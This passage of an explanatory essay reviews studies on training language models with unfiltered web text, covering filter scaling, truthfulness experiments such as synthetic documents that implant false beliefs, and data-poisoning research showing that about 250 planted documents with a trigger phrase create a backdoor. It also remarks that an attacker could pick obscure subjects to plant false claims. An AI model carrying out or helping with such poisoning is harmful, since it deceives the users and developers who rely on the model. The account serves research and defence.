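| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

For each training set and model size, they did separate training runs of increasing length. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step and so discourages memorising. Their main measure was the average loss on three other collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and a set of synthetic textbook-like texts. None of these is raw web text, so the test if anything favoured filtering.

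Small models did better on filtered text. At 15 million parameters, the raw pool looked as if it would never match any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the pool. From 330 million parameters upwards, it beat all five filters if training went on long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. A billion-parameter model trained on the raw pool had the lowest loss, 3.37, and there was no sign yet that larger models would stop lowering it. Ranked by the best loss for a given amount of compute, the raw pool was last at the lowest compute and first at the highest. Scores on three easy benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

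DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it had only 14 million tokens, about a hundred novels' worth, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb had. Models trained on the raw pool or on more loosely filtered data still did better with enough training.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement comes from dirty text, because the raw pool also contains the non-English text that the English filter removed, and a good page in Portuguese may teach a model something that carries over to English. The repetition filter gives the cleanest comparison, since it is the only one of the five that ignores language. It removes more than half the tokens, all from repetitive documents, and large models eventually did better with those documents than without them. So repetitive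 text seems to contain something worth learning, at least for a model that has run out of better text.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then made the pool worse by adding the random strings and shuffled web documents described earlier. The shuffled documents were new to the pool and totalled up to eight times its size.

Any amount of either type of data hurt the smallest model's performance. With random strings, the gap narrowed as models grew, as Ru and colleagues found for random tokens. Adding 20% random strings even helped a little. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings either discouraged memorising or slightly resembled real text, since the invented words had normal lengths and were separated by spaces.

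Shuffled documents hurt small models more than random strings did, but helped large models more. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled text overtook the model trained on the plain pool after about 11 billion tokens, except when the training set had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. That model had not caught up by 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to overtake the plain-pool model eventually.

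Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together, but a model can benefit from this only if it recognises that the pages are shuffled. Otherwise it would learn that English has no word order. A few words are enough to recognise a shuffled page, but at the very start of a document the model hasn't seen any.

Mohri and colleagues tested this on the 330-million-parameter model, with twice as much shuffled text as pool text. The shuffled text lowered the loss measured over whole documents but gave no advantage on the first token alone. They don't expect a larger model to do better on the first token, because the information it would need is missing.

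The mixture of writers described earlier explains why the damage is small. If two documents in three are shuffled, an ideal predictor that isn't told which kind of document it has been given still assigns a normal document at least a third of the probability it would otherwise have had. This raises the total loss on the document by at most ln 3, or about 1.1, mostly on the opening words. Averaged over the 1,024 tokens that these models process at a time, the increase is at most about 0.001 per token.

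### Why a larger model has room for bad text

To explain why size matters so much, Mohri and colleagues analyse a far simpler predictor. It turns an input into an output by multiplying it by a matrix, and the rank $r$ of the matrix limits how many independent rules it can hold. The inputs come from several kinds of text that never overlap, so in principle the predictor can always tell them apart, and each kind has its own rule. The lowest possible error is

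$$\text{error} = \sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of independent rules in the data and $\sigma_j^2$ is the error saved by learning the $j$-th, in descending order.

Suppose there are three useful rules, worth 5, 3 and 1, and a junk rule worth 4. A predictor with room for three rules does best by learning those worth 5, 4 and 3, so the junk rule displaces the useful rule worth 1. With room for four, the predictor learns them all, and the junk rule displaces nothing useful. Gibberish, unlike menus and boilerplate, has no rule to learn, so it never displaces a useful one.

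The formula describes where training ends up with unlimited data, but not how long it takes to get there. It therefore omits the main effect Allen-Zhu and Li found from junk biographies, which was to slow the learning of useful ones. It also makes the strong assumption that the kinds of text never overlap. This holds for shuffled text after the first few words, but not for a false article written in the style of an encyclopedia.

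Mohri and colleagues treat false text separately, with a model that answers a question according to the similar pages in its training text. If a share $q$ of those pages gives the right answer, filtering lowers the loss on that answer by

$$-\ln\left(q + (1-q)\,\frac{\text{share of wrong pages kept}}{\text{share of right pages kept}}\right)$$

A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the pages with wrong answers than of the pages with right ones. GPT-3's quality classifier scored unreliable news outlets no lower than reliable ones, so it would keep about the same share of each and bring almost no benefit. A very strict filter can do harm if it removes nearly all the pages with the right answer.

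To estimate $q$, they searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from MMLU exam questions and had a small GPT-5 model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratios were higher in astronomy and college biology, and in world religions they found no contradicting pages. If $q$ is about 0.92, as the genetics figures suggest, even a perfect filter would lower the loss on the right answer by only about 0.08. But they picked subjects with rare keywords to make the search practical, and people seldom run misinformation campaigns about genetics exam questions, so $q$ could be much lower for topics like vaccines or elections.

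### Rereading good pages or starting on poor ones

The idea that filters should depend on compute is older than this paper. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs with the closest match between caption and image, as scored by an existing model.

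When the model was trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, training on the unfiltered pool worked better. By then, a model trained on filtered data had used each pair more than thirty times, and Goyal and colleagues propose that a pair's usefulness halves after a certain number of uses. In their data, pairs from the best tenth of the pool were less useful after four uses than fresh pairs from the fourth-best tenth. With another way of ranking the pairs, it was best to keep the top 10% for short runs, 20% for medium runs and 30% for long runs.

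Those figures don't transfer directly to language models. A CLIP model learns by comparing each image-text pair with others, so doubling the data quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues also expect the reversal to come later with larger pools. The more relevant finding is that the best filter gets gradually looser as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

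For text, the usual reference on repeating training data is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023). *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper as showing that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four epochs, after which the returns fall off.

Fang and colleagues tried to raise this limit. They trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. One pass through that much of DCLM-Baseline, which is the best-scoring tenth of RefinedWeb, gave a score of 55.0 on the DataComp-LM scale. Ten passes through a tenth as much text gave 48.9, but doubling the weight decay raised this to 52.3. That was higher than the score from a single pass through ten times as much RefinedWeb text.

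Ten passes over the best text beat a single pass over everything in Fang and colleagues' experiment, but the unfiltered pool won on the miniature web. The results differ because of how much distinct text each model had for its size. Fang and colleagues' model had two distinct tokens of filtered text per parameter. On the miniature web, a model with a billion parameters had less than a tenth of a RefinedWeb token per parameter and about a seventieth of a DCLM-Baseline token, which is too little for any setting of weight decay to make up for. Total compute doesn't explain the difference, since Fang and colleagues' run used about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, far more than the raw pool needed to win on the miniature web. They also write that heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline would probably lose to RefinedWeb once data was much scarcer than compute.

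They also show that a developer doesn't have to treat every document in a dataset the same way. When good text was plentiful, training on one copy of each of the best documents gave the best score, 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random selection. When good text was scarcer, using up to five copies of the better documents and fewer of the worse ones scored 41.2, slightly higher than the 40.4 from using about three copies of every document they kept. Olmo 3's training data similarly repeats the best web text.

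*Pre-Training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto, 2025) is another precursor to the raw-pool study, and the two share an author. It studies which training methods get the most out of a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. The raw-pool study adopts its plan of sampling a little text, scaling up the compute and then enlarging the sample, but varies the filter instead of the training method. The two questions are related because any method that makes repeated text more useful would also let a developer keep relying on filtered text for longer.

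### From 670 million tokens to 240 trillion

A result from less than three millionths of the DataComp-LM pool may not hold for the whole pool, so Mohri and colleagues compared the raw pool with RefinedWeb again on larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens. For each model size, they looked for the crossing point, the shortest training run on the raw pool that beats the best result from a RefinedWeb run of any length.

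For a model with a billion parameters, the raw pool overtook filtered text after about one epoch when the pool held 670 million tokens, three epochs at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. A pool fifteen times larger thus needed about 150 times as much training. If this trend continued, a model of that size would soon overfit before the raw pool overtook the filtered text. This already happened with an 80-million-parameter model on the largest pool. Larger models needed far fewer epochs, so the raw pool can keep outperforming filtered text as the pool grows, but only if the model grows as well.

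To extend this to all 240 trillion tokens, they tried two rules for how the model would grow. One trains on 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, and the other trains for four epochs, as Muennighoff and colleagues recommend. Under each rule, every model size gives one pool size at which the crossing occurs and the compute needed to reach it. They fitted a power law to these points and extrapolated it to 240 trillion tokens. Both rules gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

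The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Compute is roughly $6ND$, so we can work out what each rule implies. The last row adds a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs for comparison.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens read | Epochs on the raw pool | Distinct RefinedWeb tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOPs, four epochs | 174 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10³⁰ FLOPs, 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 | 1.9 |
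| 10²⁶ FLOPs, 600 tokens per parameter | 0.17 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.4 | 190 |

The first two rows describe models that differ tenfold in size. A developer might be able to trade parameters for epochs like this at the same cost, but this apparent trade-off may be a coincidence of two long extrapolations.

The prediction is a long extrapolation. The sampled pools differ in size by a factor of 15, while the prediction concerns a pool 24,000 times larger than the biggest of them. The points lie almost exactly on a line, but Mohri and colleagues trained only five sizes of model, so each line has five points at most. Some crossing points are also projections from runs that stopped too early. The figures for the billion-parameter model imply that the compute needed grows roughly as the square of the pool size. If the true exponent were 10% higher, the compute estimate would be about eight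 times larger. The figure of 10³⁰ is best read as a rough guess, accurate to within a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred either way.

### How far away that is

When Mohri and colleagues wrote, the best estimates put the largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Reaching the crossing would take about 2,000 times as much compute. They cite a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the compute needed.

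Newer figures make the gap wider. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, adds that this covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and quotes Anthropic's remark that many models used "considerably less". Such a model would need at least 10,000 times more compute to reach the crossing. The largest Claude models may be somewhat closer, since, as a commenter pointed out, "most" allows for exceptions. Other companies' models may be closer too, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

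The compute used in a single training run could conceivably grow by a factor of 10,000. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If single training runs also grew fourfold a year, they would go from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOPs in between six and seven years. But 10,000 times that spending would be about $400 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output, so most of the growth would have to come from cheaper computing or from putting a larger share of compute into one run.

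Better algorithms are the reason a record-setting model can now be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and they might also reduce the compute a model needs to learn from poor text. The extrapolation holds the algorithm fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress lowers the compute at which the crossing occurs or just makes training at that scale less necessary.

Today's decision hardly depends on the exact figure. RefinedWeb's rules keep 13% of the pool, or about 31 trillion tokens at full scale. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter would go through that text about three times, and up to four epochs do little harm. On the miniature web, the raw pool gave better results when the billion-parameter model had between 0.09 and 1.3 distinct RefinedWeb tokens per parameter. The model in the last row of the table has 190. (The sizes of the Claude models are secret, so this is an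 illustration, not a description of any of them.) Even if the extrapolation is wrong by a factor of a hundred, this developer does not need the raw pool.

The same arithmetic is much less favourable to the strictest filters. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so the same run would go through it 26 times, well beyond the ten epochs that Fang and colleagues tested. At the older ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the run would still go through it nearly five times. A developer at this scale probably has to include text that a small model is better off without, rewrite that text, add other sources, or repeat only the best pages. For large runs, the evidence so far supports loosening filters but not removing them.

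Filtering still helps in shorter training runs. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three widely used web datasets. Filtered text gave significantly better results on eight tasks than a random sample of the same datasets. The datasets had enough good text for a run of that length, so including worse pages in the random sample brought no benefit.

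### What the small experiments leave out

All the models in the raw-pool study were dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in every prediction. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters process each token. Mohri and colleagues warn that such models can be less stable in training and may need more carefully chosen text. It is also unclear whether the total or the active parameter count would determine how much junk text such a model can train on without harm.

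Duplicates are a larger problem for the extrapolation. They become more common as more of the web is included, because a small random sample rarely contains two copies of the same page. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of documents were near-duplicates when they built DCLM-Baseline from a modest part of the crawl, and 83% when they used twenty times as much. RefinedWeb showed the same trend at lower levels. At full scale, then, both sides of the comparison have less distinct text than their token counts suggest, and one epoch already includes considerable repetition. This could move the crossing in either direction, depending on which side loses more to duplication.

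The pool also ends in 2022, before chatbot-written text became common on the web, and Mohri and colleagues don't know whether that will matter. Deliberately made synthetic text could change the comparison too. If poor pages help because they contain information, rewriting good pages would only delay the crossing by making the filtered text last longer. If poor pages help mainly by discouraging memorisation, synthetic text might be the better choice.

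None of the experiments included post-training, and their main measure was loss. Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, show that loss and ability can be only loosely related once reinforcement learning is involved. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. So even if training on a raw pool slightly lowers the loss, the resulting model could be a better or worse starting point for an assistant.

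The result may matter soonest where text is scarce. A billion-parameter model needed only about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to do better when trained on the raw 670-million-token pool than on its filtered version, and a single modern chip can deliver that within a day. For a language with only a few hundred million tokens on the web, a developer could easily have enough compute already for raw text to work better. Mohri and colleagues didn't test this, and a pool in one small language would differ from a random sample of the whole web, which is mostly text, good and bad, in large languages. Still, a developer would need a very good reason to filter out 87% of the available text in such a small language.

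## Do models separate true text from false text by themselves?

Random errors can cancel out because the wrong pages disagree with one another, but people who believe a myth all repeat the same thing. Next-token training should teach a myth as readily as the truth unless the surrounding text or the model's other knowledge gives evidence against the myth.

### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help. If that claim is common in the training text, a model that repeats it is predicting the text well. This differs from GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), which it gave because it had not learned multiplication well enough.

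Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models to be better at multiplication but to repeat more myths. The prediction about myths held at the time. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on trivia questions that had the same format but did not involve misconceptions.

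The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% overstates the model's performance, because "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. But Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the scores exaggerate how often GPT-3 repeated myths in general.

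The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that scores seem to improve with size even among purely pretrained models. Lin, Chua and Evans think the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, and far more capable models have come out since. So a good enough predictor seems able to learn both that people say broken mirrors bring bad luck and that this is a superstition. However, pretrained models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement comes from post-training, which uses labels.

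A high score on TruthfulQA is also weaker evidence of truthfulness than it looks, because the test's true and false answers differ in style. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses six features of style, including negation, hedging and length. Even on the new version of the test, it tells true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without using the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a decision tree that also ignores the question can reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version. However, removing the pairs of answers that differ most in style hardly changed the ranking of 14 models, so the test still seems useful for comparing models.

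### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

TruthfulQA can't show what next-token training does by itself, because nobody knows how often each myth appears in the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled the frequencies by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a right step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors are random. In another, each type of problem has one false rule that produces all its wrong solutions.

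Earlier studies usually compared the right answer with one wrong answer and counted how often the model gave the right one a higher probability. A model with 86 million parameters trained on random errors scores 87.4% by this measure, but a model can score highly without preferring truth to error. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and splits the other 0.50 equally among ten wrong answers. It is as likely to be wrong as right, yet the right answer wins every comparison because each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.05.

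Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the program producing the errors could have written, about 12 per problem on average:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take.

| Parameters | Random errors: right answer beats one wrong answer | Random errors: share against all wrong answers | Consistent false rule: share |
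|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability, a modest preference for the truth. The smaller models' low scores don't necessarily show a preference for errors, because very small models also give probability to answers that never appeared in training. A model with 3.5 million parameters gave such answers more than a third of its probability even after training on error-free arithmetic. On a second set of problems, the preference for right answers was already present at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

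The models do not prefer the truth over the consistent false rule. The share of 48.8% is slightly below half because the false solutions are a little shorter, and it rises to 49.3% when the lengths match. Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models were no more likely to favour the real paragraphs than the altered ones.

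The pairwise test exaggerates the preference, but the scattering of errors it detects helps a system that always outputs its most probable answer, as it did with the simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues. When Krestnikov's largest models wrote solutions to new problems, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on the consistent rule.

### Errors that a model can predict

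Random errors and a single false rule are extremes, and many real mistakes probably fall in between. Krestnikov tested an intermediate case with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount. A model that learns this pattern can predict each error.

The right answer's share was then only 43–45%, compared with 54–57% for random errors and about 50% for a single rule. When the choice of error depended on all the numbers in a way the models failed to learn, the share was 53–56%. So complicated errors give the truth no advantage if the model can learn their pattern. The share may have been low only because the models' arithmetic predictions were less certain, not because they favoured the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer was still almost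 twice as probable as the wrong answer that the pattern produced.

Frequency also matters more when the errors are consistent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of cases, and that rose to 90% when the rule supplied 80% of the solutions. With four random errors for every right solution, the model still gave the right answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the training frequencies.

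The paper's title reflects Krestnikov's original explanation that training favours the truth because a true system takes less information to describe than unrelated errors do. The latest version keeps this idea only as motivation. It withdraws the claim that models resist a false system more strongly the longer its description is. One of the main experiments behind that claim compared one false rule with several. Adding a second false rule raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at about 48%, so the apparent effect came from splitting the probability between the false rules. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that models slightly favour consistent errors over the truth and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size.

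Consistency can't be the only thing that decides whether a model learns an error, because one result doesn't fit. When a single rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, the right answer's share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The models were also small and trained on artificial text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

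### Groups of truthful writers

Krestnikov's maths problems contain no clues about who wrote each solution, but web pages usually do, and a model that has learned the mixture of writers described earlier can use them. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose that models also group similar writers together. The BBC and the New York Times write in a similar style and agree on many facts, so a model may learn to represent them as one type of source, a truthful "persona". It could then predict that such a source will be right about a new subject, without labels showing which sources are truthful.

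"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" describes fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and testing it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions have little to do with one another (knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help with a question about climate), so the model can't simply have learned the missing facts. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, and fine-tuning on 20% of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%.

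This looks like good evidence that pretraining had already taught the model the true answers and that fine-tuning only made it choose them more often. But the model could instead have learned to say "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues mention this shortcut, and the later work on answer styles makes it more worrying. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, which is harder to explain by chance.

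To test when a model can separate true text from false, Joshi and colleagues trained a small model on equations in which every operator symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Each equation began with the name of its source. When some sources were reliable on all the operators, the model predicted true answers on a fourth operator for a source that had been right about three others. It stopped doing this when each source was reliable on different operators. It even predicted false answers on the fourth operator for the most reliable source, because the source most like it was wrong about that operator.

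In the simulation with a truthful group, simple classifiers could extract both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever source the equation named. The model seems to have computed both answers and then given the one that matched the source. If large models do the same, they could learn a myth without losing the true answer, and later training might only have to change which answer they give.

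In real text, a model has to infer who is writing instead of reading a name, and truthful writers don't all agree or share a style. The features they do share may have little to do with truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examines ten models and argues that their representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a model could treat a false news report written in the BBC's style as if it were as reliable as the BBC.

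### Learning which source to trust

Clues about a source might also affect how much a model learns from its pages. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

The researchers first replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. The training text included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. Separate documents contained questions and answers about these people, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another tag never did. Nobody told the model what the tags meant, but it could learn from the questions and answers which source was reliable.

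In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model used the definitions from the reliable source more, even though it had learned to predict both kinds equally well during training. A model can therefore learn what an unreliable source writes without relying on it as much as on a reliable one for facts about the world, which is what people who argue for keeping all the data hope for.

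The effect was small. It became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, which fits the general finding that larger models handle mixed text better. But the unreliable source still influenced the model. In the first stage, false definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definitions, even though the questions and answers in the same training text contradicted them.

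A source's general reliability can also make a model more likely to learn its errors. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made definitions with the reliable tag correct only 95% of the time, and those with the unreliable tag wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. A mistake in an otherwise excellent encyclopedia might therefore mislead a model more than the same mistake on a page full of errors.

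It isn't clear how this works. The first stage may bring the parameter changes from reliable definitions closer to the changes that help with the questions, and measurements of the two gave this some support. It is harder to explain why, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one. This reversed when they combined the two stages. All the data were artificial, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to rely more on some sources, but not how much this happens with text from the web.

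### When every document agrees

The experiments so far gave the models some evidence for the truth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed almost all such evidence from the last round of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported the same false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents imitated sources such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers did this separately for 24 claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

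The model repeated the claims and also applied them in other tasks. It used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the same claim affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance. It usually kept to the claim even when a prompt warned that its recent training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. Its answers also mostly stayed the same after a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning didn't help either, as at most about a tenth of the answers changed sides during the reasoning in a test with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

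Blatantly false claims were the main exception. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. A false claim about a golfer's decision in 2022 held up much better when challenged. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to a claim explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well training implanted it. The inverse cube law conflicts with much other physics, whereas almost nothing else a model has learned depends on the golfer's decision. Pretraining therefore provides some protection, mainly against false claims that contradict much of what the model has learned.

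Across several model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models absorbed the false claims at least as well as smaller ones. Better learning helps a model pick up both true and false claims from consistent documents.

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. These notices weakened belief in the blatant claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were not. A model can evidently recognise a warning without taking it into account while learning.

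This is discouraging for methods that keep bad text and mark it, at least if the aim is to stop a model from believing the text. Marking did work in one arrangement, where the researchers turned the documents into chats that each began with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role, but not how it normally answers.

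Models learned the claims equally well whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. This seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results, but their training text showed how reliable each tag was on the same kind of statement. A famous name in a synthetic document had only its general reputation, and hardly any documents contradicted the claims, so the model had few alternatives to learn. Consistency between the documents and clear statements of the false claim mattered much more than the apparent credibility of the source.

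Ordinary pretraining is less one-sided than this experiment, because the data also includes true pages about the same subjects as the false ones, and there is no final round of training in which half the documents promote one falsehood. The experiment therefore shows that being false doesn't by itself prevent a plausible claim from being learned. It doesn't show how much false text it would take to outweigh the truth in an ordinary training set.

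### Which errors wash out

For some subjects, true pages far outnumber false ones. In the small check of exam facts by Mohri and colleagues, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. On average, another 10 to 14 pages covered the subject but neither supported nor contradicted the fact. With majorities this large, it probably doesn't matter much whether the wrong pages agree with one another. Krestnikov's models usually followed the majority when the errors were consistent, and should do so when the majority is right.

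But Mohri and colleagues' check, which they call "very brief", did not cover subjects where a popular false story competes with the truth. On those subjects, a model can't tell which claim is true just from how many pages repeat it. The web also contains pages that debunk these stories, and the newer TruthfulQA scores suggest that large models learn from them, though post-training still raises the scores considerably.

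Random factual errors are the safest to leave in the training data, as long as the right answer remains the most common one and the model gives its most probable answer. A model can also answer correctly despite a popular myth if enough pages contradict the myth, if its believers write in a recognisable way, or if it conflicts with much else the model has learned. Models are least protected on obscure subjects where a few pages agree on a plausible false claim and hardly anyone has written down the truth. A larger model may only learn the mistake more efficiently, and a quality classifier is unlikely to remove a well-written page. Someone who wanted to plant a false claim could deliberately choose such a subject.

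## Can harmful text be outvoted by good text or corrected by later training?

A developer who leaves harmful text in the training data is relying either on good text to outnumber it so heavily that it has no effect, or on post-training to correct whatever the model learned from it. A large majority of good text usually outweighs ordinary mistakes, but it protects much less against text that somebody has planted on purpose.

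### A few hundred documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it takes to create one. They chose a backdoor that does little damage: the trigger makes the model write gibberish. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and twice as much. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

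A hundred planted documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If success depended on the share of planted text, the largest model should have needed more than 5,000 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of planted examples worked.

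Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more documents. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training.

### Why more clean text doesn't help

The averaging that removes random errors works within a context, not over the whole training set. If 100,000 pages name Paris as the capital of France and 250 planted pages name Copenhagen, the wrong answer gets a probability of only about 0.25%. But if the planted pages also contain a phrase that hardly anyone else uses, the best predictor gives the planted continuation after that phrase the probability

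$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{n_{\text{planted}}}{n_{\text{planted}} + n_{\text{clean with phrase}}}$$

Clean pages without the phrase don't appear in this formula, so even billions of them don't change the probability. If no clean page contains the phrase, the probability is 1. The case for keeping all the text depends on the model's ability to use cues to tell careless writers from careful ones. A model with that ability can use a trigger in the same way, which makes backdoors possible.

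The formula describes the best predictor, and a real model needs enough training to approach it. This is presumably why 100 documents failed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training updates that include planted text. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

False claims about obscure subjects don't need a trigger, because few other pages contradict them. Alber and colleagues studied medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made misinformation 0.001% of the training data, and harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Misinformation that makes up 0.001% of the whole dataset may make up far more of the text about a particular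 treatment.

The models' scores on standard benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who looked only at those would have noticed nothing. To catch harmful answers, Alber and colleagues checked the models' output against a database of known medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. It works without cleaning the training text, but only because people have already recorded which medical relationships are true.

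### When clean examples strengthen the bad ones

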